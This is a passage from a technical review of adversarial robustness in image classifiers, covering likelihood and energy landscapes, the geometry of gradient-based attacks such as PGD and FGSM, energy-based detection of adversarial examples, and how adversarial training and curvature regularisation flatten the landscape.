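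The ratio depends on how evenly the slope is spread over the pixel values. It reaches its maximum of √3,072, about 55, when all entries of the gradient have the same absolute value. It falls to 1 when only one entry is non-zero, because half of all random perturbations then move that pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction. Two networks with the same approximate mass score can therefore differ greatly in their worst-case drop.

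How evenly the slope is spread across pixels can vary between real networks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, computed the slope of the margin with respect to each pixel value for 100 MNIST images. They counted entries close to zero as zeros, and these made up 1.1% of the entries in a standard network and 54.0% in an adversarially trained one. Part of this difference arises because they used the same threshold for both networks, although the l1 norm of the slope was ten times smaller in the adversarially trained one. But shrinking every entry tenfold would raise the share from 1.1% to only about 11%, so the slope must also have become concentrated on fewer pixels.

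Image size also affects the ratio. Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, which keeps the activations at a constant scale. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this makes the l1 norm of the loss gradient initially grow in proportion to √d. In their one-layer example, the length of the gradient stays roughly constant. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the worst-case change would be 7 times as large, while the typical change under random signs would be the same. In their experiments, vulnerability still grew with image size after both standard and PGD training, but strong regularisation weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

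FGSM follows the loss gradient instead of g, so an FGSM step changes log p(x) by some amount between −ε‖g‖₁ and +ε‖g‖₁. The geometry alone doesn't determine the exact amount. Flatness along random directions is compatible with a large drop along an attack direction but doesn't imply one.

### How far away the decision boundary is

Several theoretical results make this comparison with distances instead of slopes. They concern the network's label, not its likelihood, but the geometry is the same. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's label.

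Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to attackers who can search only within a random subspace. In a linear classifier, the shortest path to the decision boundary runs along the gradient of the margin. An attacker confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space can use only the gradient's projection onto that subspace, whose squared length is on average m/d of the full gradient's. The attacker's shortest path is therefore about √(d/m) times as long. The case m = 1 corresponds to random noise, and m = d to an unrestricted attack.

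For a CIFAR-10 image and a single random plane, √(3,072/2) is about 39. An attacker confined to the plane of a landscape plot would typically have to move about 39 times as far as an unrestricted attacker to change the label, even along the plane's most harmful direction, though this figure varies a lot between planes. The factor falls to only 10 when the attacker can combine about 31 random directions, or 1% of the input dimensions.

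Neural networks aren't linear, and a random perturbation must be so large to reach the boundary that the boundary could curve over that distance. Fawzi and colleagues proved that roughly the same factor holds if the boundary's curvature is small enough. They then tested the prediction on trained networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the subspace had 1% of the dimensions, the measured distances were on average 1.10 times the predicted ones for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.04 times for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. They couldn't easily measure the curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional sections of the boundary, which looked nearly straight except where the regions of several classes met.

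Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved the corresponding result for other distance measures. For noise drawn uniformly from an l-infinity ball, the ratio between random and worst-case distances is on the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the slope of the classifier. For a randomly oriented w, the ratio is √(2/π)·√d, the same factor of 44 as in the calculation for CIFAR-10. On VGG-19, their formula closely predicted the noise level at which 1.5% of random perturbations changed the label, an l-infinity radius roughly 160 times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. They also found that most ImageNet pictures kept their label when stored with only 3 bits, which visibly distorts them.

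Yu and colleagues illustrated the same gap by plotting the margin around CIFAR-10 images. The decision boundary was far from the clean image along a random direction, but along directions computed from three attack objectives, the network sometimes gave a wrong label after a change of one brightness step per pixel value.

For this reason, researchers testing whether a defence works usually include an attack direction in the plot. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used one direction pointing towards an adversarial example and one random direction orthogonal to it. The loss surface had many spikes and local minima, which suggested that the defence resisted attacks by obstructing gradient descent rather than by removing adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues also used one FGSM direction in some of their plots, but Φ uses only random planes.

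### Slope and curvature

The calculations for log p(x) so far treat its slope as constant. A better approximation for a perturbation δ adds a second-order term:

log p(x + δ) ≈ log p(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes with position. If the likelihood had a slope but no curvature, any step that lowered it would raise it by the same amount when reversed. A likelihood that falls in every direction from the clean image must have a peak there. Averaging the relative likelihood at x + δ and x − δ isolates the curvature, because the slope terms cancel.

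Φ does not separate them, because it records how steep the landscape is at each point but not which way it slopes. It would still miss much less than a score computed only at the clean image, since the slope is zero at the top of a smooth peak and nonzero only at the surrounding grid points.

Suppose log p(x) is a tilted plane in one network, with a gradient of length 10 everywhere. In another, it is a cone with its tip at the clean image that falls by 10 per unit of l2 distance. The cone's gradient also has length 10 except at the tip, so the two networks have practically the same Φ. A random sign vector scaled by ε = 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74. Adding it to the clean image typically changes log p(x) by about 0.3 in either direction on the plane, but always lowers it by 17.4 on the cone. The rule that a random direction captures only 1/√d of the gradient fails on the cone because its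 gradient points straight back at the clean image from every grid point. The plot and Φ therefore contain different information, and a large negative Φ alone doesn't show that the clean image is on a peak.

Curvature also limits how much robustness a gentle slope at the clean image can guarantee. Yu and colleagues used the second-order approximation to bound how much a perturbation can change the margin, and the bound grows with both the slopes and the magnitudes of the Hessian's eigenvalues. They considered that controlling the eigenvalues during training would take too much computation, so they penalised only the slope of the margin. On CIFAR-10, under a multi-step attack similar to PGD, their network was 54.6% accurate for perturbations of up to 3/255, against 64.2% for adversarial training. At 9/255 the accuracies were 20.3% and 41.1%. They attributed the widening gap to the approximation,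 which is accurate only close to the clean image. Adversarial training can reduce curvature as well as slope.

### Input space and weight space

Researchers had studied flatness long before this, but mostly in weight space. One can draw the same kind of plot there by keeping the images fixed and moving the network's weights along two directions. According to a popular hypothesis, networks generalise well to new images when training ends in a wide, flat valley in weight space. Lin and colleagues measure flatness in input space, with the weights fixed.

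Yu and colleagues compared the loss surfaces in weight space and input space of two ResNets with the same architecture, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. Both classified about 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, the standard network's accuracy was 0.0% and the adversarially trained network's was 44.71%. In weight space, both had a wide, flat valley, and the plots showed no obvious difference that could explain the gap in robustness. In input space, the standard network's loss had a deep, narrow valley around the clean image, while the adversarially trained network's valley was much wider and flatter.

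The comparison provides a counterexample, which is enough to show that a flat valley in weight space doesn't guarantee robustness. It is weaker evidence that flatness in input space explains robustness, because it involves only two networks and Yu and colleagues judged the surfaces by eye.

They also found that the cross-entropy loss is a poor quantity to plot, because large parts of the surface, where the network is confident, look blank. In a ten-class example, they set the nine wrong logits to 1 and varied the correct one. Raising the correct logit from 5 to 9 increases the margin from 4 to 8, but lowers the loss only from 0.15 to less than 0.01. They plotted the margin instead, which also shows the decision boundary as the line where it equals zero. The log-sum-exp avoids the blank areas too, since it rises from 5.15 to 9.00 in the same example. But unlike the margin, it has no fixed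 value at the decision boundary, so a likelihood landscape doesn't show where the label changes.

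## Standard training: steep landscapes and where adversarial examples lie

Lin and colleagues examined undefended networks using landscape plots for a few images, histograms over the CIFAR-10 test set, and Φ scores. All three indicate that log p(x) changes sharply close to an image. Lin and colleagues concluded that attackers exploit a drop in likelihood, but later researchers found that the most common attack usually raises likelihood.

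### The plots, histograms and scores

The main plot shows one CIFAR-10 test image and a standard-trained DDNet, a convolutional network from earlier research on a defence called distillation. The likelihood drops considerably within a small distance of the image. Lin and colleagues report the same trends over many samples but give no number. Their appendix compares weaker and stronger defences around two more images with DDNet and one with ResNet-18. The published plots along random directions therefore cover four images, and each plotted plane captures only a tiny part of the gradient.

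The histograms cover far more images. One shows log p(x) for all the clean test images, and another for randomly perturbed copies. For the undefended DDNet, the perturbed copies have lower likelihoods, and the two histograms overlap much less than they do for the defended networks.

This is better evidence for peaks than a steep slope would be, because a slope without curvature would widen the second histogram but not shift its centre. However, the paper doesn't give the size of the random perturbations, and strong enough noise makes any classifier less confident. The histograms also don't pair each image with its perturbed copy, so they don't show what share of the images lost likelihood.

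On CIFAR-10, the Φ scores of undefended networks are −13,036 for DDNet and −13,974 for ResNet-18. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, they are −9,436 for LeNet (a small, early convolutional network) and −12,953 for ResNet-18. In absolute value, these scores are about 6 to 27 times as large as those of defended networks with the same architecture and dataset. PGD reduced the accuracy of all four undefended networks to 1.7% or less.

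### What cross-entropy constrains

Because a logit shift leaves the loss unchanged, cross-entropy puts no direct pressure on log p(x). It does put pressure on the differences between logits, and this pressure never quite stops. If an image already has the right label, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 always lowers the loss further. The three-class example from earlier had logits of (4, 1, 0) for the clean cat photograph and (3, 1.5, 0) for the perturbed one. Scaling both has the following effect:

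| Logits multiplied by | Loss on the clean image | Relative likelihood of the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 0.0028 | −1.95 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | −2.99 |

The drop in likelihood more than triples, although the network still labels both images "cat". A network can become steeper in this way when it is trained for many epochs on images it already classifies correctly. Lin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and do not mention weight decay, which would have restrained the growth of the logits.

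Standard training also computes the loss only at the training images, so the logits can fall a few brightness steps away without raising the loss. This could produce peaks like those in the landscape Lin and colleagues plotted, but a smooth enough network could achieve the same loss without them.

Direct measurements of log p(x) during training come from adversarial training, so they are only indirect evidence about standard training. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that the energy of training images kept falling even after the network had fitted them, so their log-sum-exp kept rising. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, found that the change in the energy E(x) of adversarial examples at each weight update fluctuated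 around zero, and concluded that classification doesn't optimise E(x) well. The two findings are compatible if a small average drift accumulates over thousands of noisy updates. Both are consistent with the likelihood changing as a side effect of minimising the loss.

### Dataset bias as an explanation

Lin and colleagues suggest a different cause. The network gives a high likelihood to unseen test images, but not to slightly perturbed versions of them. They take this as a sign of dataset bias, meaning that the training and test images share some regularity that random noise destroys. The candidates they mention are chromatic aberration, a colour fringe that lenses produce, and JPEG compression artefacts. They also connect the idea to a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples are a property of datasets more than of models.

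The behaviour on test images is evidence against the network having merely memorised individual training images, but it doesn't single out dataset bias as the cause. Neighbouring pixels in almost any photograph have similar values, and independent random changes to every pixel disrupt this too. A network that responds to this smoothness has learned a property of photographs in general rather than a quirk of CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues ran no experiment that removed compression artefacts or colour fringes and measured the landscape again. They are also less definite in their introduction, where they write that the cause "isn't clear".

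Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on images with Gaussian noise at three strengths, then generated pictures by following the gradients of the logits. Only the strongest noise gave clearly recognisable cars, birds and ships. They explain this by saying that training on noisy images lowers the energy of those images, which makes the energy around real images lower and flatter. If they are right, the steepness under standard training comes partly from the lack of noise in the training data. This evidence is indirect, because they judged the generated pictures and didn't report the networks' landscapes.

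### From steepness to vulnerability

One can set out the argument that Lin and colleagues make as follows:

1. Standard training places images on narrow peaks of likelihood.
2. A small step in pixel space takes an image off its peak.
3. Attackers exploit this drop in likelihood.
4. Narrow peaks therefore explain why standard networks are vulnerable.

The histograms support the claim about peaks for random directions, but other evidence is less favourable. Srinivas and Fleuret had found that noisy images were on average more likely than clean ones under a standard network's logits. Zhu and colleagues plotted a standard network's joint energy E(x, y), which is minus the correct logit, along two random directions around one CIFAR-10 image. The landscape was sharp, but its lowest-energy point lay to one side of the image. Since the loss equals E(x, y) − E(x), the joint and marginal energies are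 nearly equal wherever the network confidently gives the right label. The plot therefore suggests that log p(x) was also higher slightly away from the image. One image isn't enough to tell how common this is, but it shows that a steep landscape need not peak at the image.

An input can also move off a likelihood peak without being misclassified. Random perturbations lower the likelihood in Lin and colleagues' plots, yet random noise has to be many times larger than an adversarial perturbation before it changes a network's label. Many points near an image therefore have a lower likelihood but are still classified correctly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood and accuracy don't correspond one to one. Their argument works only if the drop in likelihood matters specifically to attacks.

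They give little evidence that adversarial examples exploit the drop. They cite the histogram of the undefended network, but it includes only clean and randomly perturbed images, not adversarial ones. They also plot one landscape of an undefended DDNet along an FGSM direction, but they use it to compare defences and don't discuss whether the likelihood rises or falls towards the adversarial example.

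### Attacks that raise the likelihood

Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, measured the energy of adversarial examples. They attacked standard networks with untargeted PGD, which raises the loss on the correct label without aiming for any particular wrong one. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and took up to 40 steps of 1/255. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the adversarial images had much lower energy than the clean ones, with hardly any overlap between the two distributions, so the network gave the adversarial images a higher log p(x).

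The gap was large enough to serve as a detector. Beadini and Masi chose an energy threshold on a validation set and flagged every image below it as adversarial:

| Dataset | Attack and budget | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | PGD, 8/255 | 98.24% | 1.37% |
| Imagenette | PGD, 16/255 | 99.6% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 98.38% | 1.62% |
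| CIFAR-10 | APGD, 8/255 | 85.45% | 1.19% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The CIFAR-10 rows mean that at least 85% of the adversarial images had a higher likelihood than almost all clean images. A detector that flags *high* likelihoods would have failed if attacks worked by pushing images into low-likelihood regions.

Mirza and colleagues, including Beadini and Masi, repeated the comparison with more attacks. Their main network was a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training and 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the attacks had an l-infinity budget of 8/255, except one that limits the l2 distance.

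| Attack | How it works | Effect on log p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Raises the cross-entropy loss | Large increase; distributions almost separate |
| PGD with the TRADES loss | Raises the divergence from the clean class probabilities | Similar increase, though many images keep their correct label |
| APGD | Raises the cross-entropy loss with adaptive steps | Increase, except for a tiny fraction of images |
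| APGD-T | Aims for a chosen wrong label | Decrease |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label | Decrease |
| Square | Searches randomly without gradients | Mostly overlaps with clean images |
| Carlini–Wagner | Lowers the margin, under an l2 constraint | Mostly overlaps with clean images |

The effect grows with the strength of the attack. As the number of PGD steps rose, the WideResNet's accuracy fell from 94.78% to 8.58%, then 0.18%, then zero, and the average energy became steadily more negative. The effect also depends on the network's depth. Among ResNets with 20, 32 and 56 layers, the energy fell much less in the deeper ones on CIFAR-10. Mirza and colleagues found a smaller gap on CIFAR-100, where the average energy was about −50 in all three after many steps.

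*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, provides some independent support. It tested PGD on an energy-based model called EPN and found that a larger l-infinity budget led to higher densities for the adversarial images, while a low density was a fairly reliable sign of l2 attacks. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, extended the comparison to ten attacks, including FGSM, and to ImageNet, and again found that the shift in energy depends on the attack.

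### Why the direction depends on the attack

Mirza and colleagues explain the increase using the formula for the loss. An untargeted attack maximises log p(x) − log p(x, y), so each step follows the slope of log p(x) upwards and the slope of the correct logit downwards. A targeted attack minimises the same expression for its chosen label, so each step follows the slope of log p(x) downwards and the slope of the chosen label's logit upwards.

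The signs alone don't determine the result, because the two slopes are not independent. When the network is confident in the correct label, log p(x) is nearly the same as the correct logit plus a constant, and the attack is trying to lower that logit. The likelihood can therefore fall at first. A simplified attack on the three-class example illustrates what happens next. Suppose that every step lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 1:

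| Step | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Loss for "cat" | Loss for "dog" | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1, 0) | 0.07 | 3.07 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | 0.35 | 1.35 | −0.72 |
| 2 | (2, 3, 0) | 1.35 | 0.35 | −0.72 |
| 3 | (1, 4, 0) | 3.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 5, 0) | 5.01 | 0.01 | +0.95 |
| 5 | (−1, 6, 0) | 7.00 | 0.00 | +1.94 |

The label changes between steps 1 and 2, where the likelihood is lowest. After that, the dog logit dominates the log-sum-exp, and raising it makes the image more likely than the clean one. An untargeted attack can keep raising the loss for "cat", which has no upper limit. An attack that targets "dog" can barely reduce its loss after step 3, and an attack that minimises the perturbation needed to change the label stops near the boundary.

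This is only a sketch, because real attacks change pixels, not logits. But it matches the measured pattern fairly well. Strong untargeted attacks raise the likelihood, while targeted and boundary-seeking attacks lower it or leave it about the same. The sketch also suggests that a weak attack, such as a short FGSM step, might lower the likelihood in a network where 40 steps of PGD raise it. Lin and colleagues' account could therefore be right about some adversarial examples, but not in general.

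In the table, the joint energy of the correct label rises from −4 to +1 over the five steps, while the marginal energy E(x), the quantity in the studies by Beadini and Masi and by Mirza and colleagues, falls from −4.07 to −6.00. Zhu and colleagues mean the joint energy when they describe adversarial examples as "high-energy samples near the real data", so their description doesn't contradict the fall in E(x).

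### Low density under another model

The older view that adversarial examples have low probability rests on a different kind of measurement. *PixelDefend* (2017) scored adversarial examples for a ResNet with PixelCNN, a separate generative model trained to estimate the density of images. PixelCNN had no information about the ResNet or the attacks, yet it gave perturbed images considerably different likelihoods from clean ones. *PixelDefend* proposed that adversarial examples lie in low-density regions of the image distribution. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) also reports that PGD examples on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, had significantly lower PixelCNN likelihoods than natural images.

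These results don't conflict with those of Beadini and Masi, because the densities come from different models. An image can be unlikely under a model of natural images and very likely under the classifier it fools. Mirza and colleagues make this distinction. They use "more likely" to refer only to the classifier's own p(x), and they accept that such attacks move images away from the real data. Lin and colleagues don't keep the two densities separate when they argue from the low probability of adversarial examples under the data distribution to a drop in the classifier's log p(x).

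Adversarial examples need not have low likelihood, even under a separate density model. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, an attacker with access to the PixelCNN optimised for both misclassification and high likelihood. The resulting images fooled the classifier and had higher PixelCNN likelihoods than the natural images they came from.

### What remains of the argument

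The PGD results also weaken the claim that clean images sit on peaks, because untargeted PGD almost always finds a more likely point within the budget. The plots along random directions can still be accurate, since a few steep upward directions are easy to miss among 3,072 dimensions. A clean image may be on something closer to a narrow ridge, where most random steps lead down but a carefully chosen one leads up. However, this interpretation combines measurements on different networks. Lin and colleagues used DDNet and ResNet-18, and neither Beadini and Masi nor Mirza and colleagues report landscapes along random directions for the networks they attacked.

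An attack doesn't need to change log p(x) much in either direction. Beadini and Masi designed a variant of PGD called High-Energy PGD, which maximises L + λE(x) with λ = 1.2 so that the energy stays close to that of clean images. On Imagenette, the energies of the attacked images largely overlapped with those of clean images, which made Beadini and Masi's detector useless. As the number of steps increased, accuracy fell from 84% to 14%, then 1%, then zero, only slightly more slowly than under ordinary PGD.

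Substituting L = E(x, y) − E(x) turns the new objective into E(x, y) + 0.2E(x), which shows why this works. The attack mainly lowers the correct logit and no longer gains from raising the log-sum-exp. Zhu and colleagues had already tested λ = 1, which leaves only the correct logit. On a standard WideResNet-28-10 with a budget of 8/255, this attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, while the normal attack reduced it to 0.12%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 0.10% under this attack and 0.08% under the normal one.

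To change a label, an attacker has to change the margin. Steep logits let a small perturbation do this, and they also let log p(x) rise or fall sharply, depending on which logits the attack moves and how far. A steep likelihood in either direction can therefore be a sign of the sensitivity that attackers use, even though low likelihood does not make an image adversarial.

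## How adversarial training changes the landscape

Adversarial training makes a network's loss less sensitive to small changes in an image. Lin and colleagues found that it also flattens log p(x). This must be a side effect, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged on perturbed images, just as it does on clean ones.

### A penalty on the slope of the loss

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss within the budget. By the first-order result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this is roughly

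max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

To first order, adversarial training is standard training plus a penalty on the l1 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, weighted by ε. This gradient is Jᵀ(p − e_y), which differs from Jᵀp, the slope of log p(x). The penalty is unaffected by any slope that all the logits share, and it shrinks as the network becomes certain of the correct label.

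A network with two classes shows how much this certainty matters. Let the logits be m/2 for the correct class and −m/2 for the other, so that they sum to zero and m is the margin. Then

slope of the loss = −(1 − p_y)·∇m

slope of log p(x) = (p_y − ½)·∇m

When the correct label has a probability of 75%, log p(x) and the loss are equally steep. At 99%, log p(x) is 49 times as steep as the loss. Under the first-order formula alone, a network could reduce the penalty simply by becoming more confident, which would make its likelihood steeper.

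The formula is misleading here, because PGD searches for the actual maximum of the loss and not for its linear approximation. In the earlier cat example, the margin was 2 and the worst perturbation within 8/255 reduced it by 2.4. Suppose that cat and dog are the only classes and that the margin is linear across the whole budget. Multiplying the logits by a constant then has these effects:

| Logits multiplied by | Clean loss | Clean loss plus first-order penalty | Actual worst-case loss |
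|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1.46 |

Tripling the logits almost eliminates the approximate loss but raises the real one, because the network still mislabels the perturbed image and is now more confident about it. Halving the slope of the margin instead would reduce the worst-case loss from 0.91 to 0.37. Adversarial training thus discourages large logits as long as the attack succeeds on a fair share of the training images, whereas standard training does not discourage them once the network labels its images correctly.

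### How much the likelihood flattens

For their main plot, Lin and colleagues trained a DDNet on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps and a budget of 6/255. Around the test image where the undefended network's likelihood fell sharply, the adversarially trained network gave perturbed points nearly the same likelihood as the clean one. The Φ scores of four other adversarially trained networks confirm the difference over whole test sets:

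| Network and dataset | Training budget | Φ, standard | Φ, adversarial | PGD accuracy, standard | PGD accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNet, CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | −13,036 | −2,066 | 1.7% | 45.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | −13,974 | −1,055 | 0.1% | 57.48% |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 10/255 | −9,436 | −1,504 | 0.0% | 62.64% |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 10/255 | −12,953 | −1,258 | 0.1% | 65.24% |

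Adversarial training made the slopes 6 to 13 times smaller. The test attacks had larger budgets than the training attacks, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 25/255 for Fashion-MNIST, so the networks also resisted larger perturbations than those in training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.69% to 85.32% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but only by about two points for the networks on Fashion-MNIST.

Lin and colleagues also trained a series of DDNets with increasing budgets and found that a larger budget brought Φ closer to zero and raised accuracy under PGD. Landscape plots for individual images followed the same trend, so the flattening was not an accident of one training run. The trend doesn't establish that the flatter likelihood causes the robustness, since a larger budget could produce both by reducing the differences between the logits' slopes.

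The histograms of log p(x) also suggest that adversarial training makes the peaks around clean images less sharply curved. In the adversarially trained DDNets, the histogram for randomly perturbed images lies much closer to the one for clean images than it does in the undefended network. A gentler slope alone wouldn't explain this, because it wouldn't move the centre of the perturbed histogram.

Stronger adversarial training also gave the histogram of clean images a longer tail towards low likelihoods. Lin and colleagues don't explain this, but perhaps the network's logits stay small for images that it can't classify reliably under attack, as the two-class calculation would predict.

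Adversarial training also flattened the likelihood along the FGSM attack direction in the landscape that Lin and colleagues plotted. In 2024, Mirza and colleagues provided broader evidence by attacking eight published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained with some form of adversarial training. The classifiers' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 49.25% to 70.69%. For each test image, Mirza and colleagues computed the energy of the clean image minus the energy of the attacked one, E(x) − E(x*). Since log p(x) is minus the energy up to a constant, this difference equals the log-likelihood of the attacked image minus that of the clean one. The differences were closer to zero and less spread out in the more robust classifiers.

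The eight classifiers differ in more than their flatness, and several had extra real or synthetic training images. The result is still useful because Φ doesn't measure how the likelihood changes along an attack, and here that change shrinks too.

### Why the likelihood flattens too

Zhu and colleagues followed the energies during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, over 50 epochs in which the network converged. They separated two changes. The first is the effect of the attack while the weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of the following weight update on the same adversarial image. For the joint energy E(x, y), these are

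attack: E(x_adv, y) − E(x, y)

update: E_new(x_adv, y) − E_old(x_adv, y)

Throughout training, the attacks raised the joint energy and the updates lowered it again. Zhu and colleagues argue that repeating this cycle creates a region of flat, low energy around real images. Their plot of the joint energy around one image is consistent with this, since the energy near the image is smoother and lower than in a standard network, although the lowest point is still to one side of the image.

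The updates had no such consistent effect on the marginal energy E(x), whose average change fluctuated around zero. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with a flattening of log p(x). The earlier calculation, in which training adjusts the logits directly, suggests why both can be true. A step of size η changes the joint energy by −η(1 − p_y) and the marginal energy by −η(p_y − Σ_c p_c²). Two perturbed photographs of a cat illustrate the difference:

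| Label after the attack | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Change in E(x, y) | Change in E(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.30η | −0.16η |
| Dog | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | −0.80η | +0.34η |

The joint energy falls in both cases. The marginal energy E(x) falls if the attack failed and rises if it succeeded. If attacks like these succeeded on about a third of the images, the average change in E(x) would be zero, even though every update changed it. The calculation is only a rough model of real training, but it reproduces the pattern Zhu and colleagues measured.

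The signs also indicate how adversarial training could flatten the landscape. Strong untargeted attacks on a standard network often end at points that the network confidently misclassifies and that have a higher likelihood than the clean image. Training lowers the likelihood of such points, and it raises the likelihood of a perturbed image that is still classified correctly but has become less likely. Both updates bring the likelihood closer to that of the clean image. An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary is an exception, because its likelihood may already be low and training lowers it further until the network classifies the image correctly.

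Over the course of training, weight decay also pushes the logits towards summing to zero, as the column-sum argument showed. When they do, the class probabilities determine log p(x) up to a constant. If adversarial training then makes the class probabilities similar at the clean and perturbed images, the likelihoods must be similar too. Confident, correct predictions at both images don't guarantee similar likelihoods. In the two-class network, probabilities of 99% and 99.99% correspond to margins of about 4.6 and 9.2, so log p(x) differs by 2.3 even though both losses are tiny. The pressure against large logits is also needed to keep such differences from growing.

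PGD moves images to points with very different energies. Mirza and colleagues propose that adversarial training flattens the landscape because the network has to reconcile these energies with those of natural images to classify both correctly. This can't be strictly true, because adding the same constant to all of a perturbed image's logits could give it any energy without changing its predicted label. The explanation is more plausible as a description of what ordinary training does in a network where such shifts are small.

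The flattening can also reverse late in training. Mirza and colleagues (2024) plotted the energies of CIFAR-10 training images during adversarial training with five PGD steps. After one epoch, most adversarial images had a high loss. By epoch 50, only images with high energy still produced strong adversarial examples, and by epoch 100 most adversarial images had a loss close to zero. The energies ranged from about −4 to −2 at the start and from about −15 to −5 at the end, so the logits had grown considerably. One would expect this growth if adversarial training stops limiting the logits once attacks on the training images fail.

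Around this stage, many networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy keeps improving on perturbed training images but falls on perturbed test images. Mirza and colleagues found that clean and adversarial training images had comparable energies during the first two phases of training. In the third phase, E(x) − E(x*) fell steeply while the error on adversarial test images rose. Adversarial images were becoming less likely relative to clean ones, so the landscape was getting steeper in the direction of the attack as robustness declined.

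TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the class probabilities of clean and perturbed images, largely avoided this divergence. Mirza and colleagues attribute its stability to the penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they rewrite as

Σ_k p(k|x)·[E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x*)

The last two terms are the difference in marginal energy. Adding a constant a to every logit of x* lowers the bracketed part by a and raises the rest by a, so the penalty doesn't change. The formula alone therefore doesn't make TRADES align the marginal energies, though the reported measurements indicate that they stay aligned in practice.

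### Lower curvature

The gradient penalty describes only the slope of the loss. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) studied how adversarial training affects the loss's curvature. They took ResNet-18 networks that had finished standard training and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from a trained network let them isolate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run.

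They measured curvature by the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image, 3,072 per image, averaged over 100 test images. An eigenvalue near zero means that the loss is almost straight along the corresponding direction. Computing the exact Hessian would have been expensive and not very informative. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their logits are zero almost everywhere although the slopes change from one piece to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared the gradients at two points a small distance h apart:

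Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones.

A comparison of attacks reveals the change in another way. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, one FGSM step should do almost as much damage as many steps of PGD. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

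| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and the strongest attack shrank from 37.8 to 4.1 percentage points. Simple attacks work about as well as complicated ones on the robust network, so it is easier to attack in this limited sense, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues remark. The more robust network is also the more linear one, which qualifies Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

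To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived bounds on the smallest l2 perturbation r* that raises the loss to the threshold for misclassification, assuming a quadratic loss and two classes. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise, g its gradient and ν ≥ 0 the largest eigenvalue. Then

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, the guaranteed distance approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches 0. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.39 at ν = 8. If two networks have the same loss and slope at the clean image, the one whose loss curves upwards more can therefore be much easier to fool.

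This upward curvature matters most if it lies in the direction an attacker would take, and it largely does. Fine-tuning reduced the curvature but aligned what was left more closely with the gradient. The average normalised inner product between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

Adversarial training could still owe its success to something else, with lower curvature as a by-product. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly and trained on no adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of

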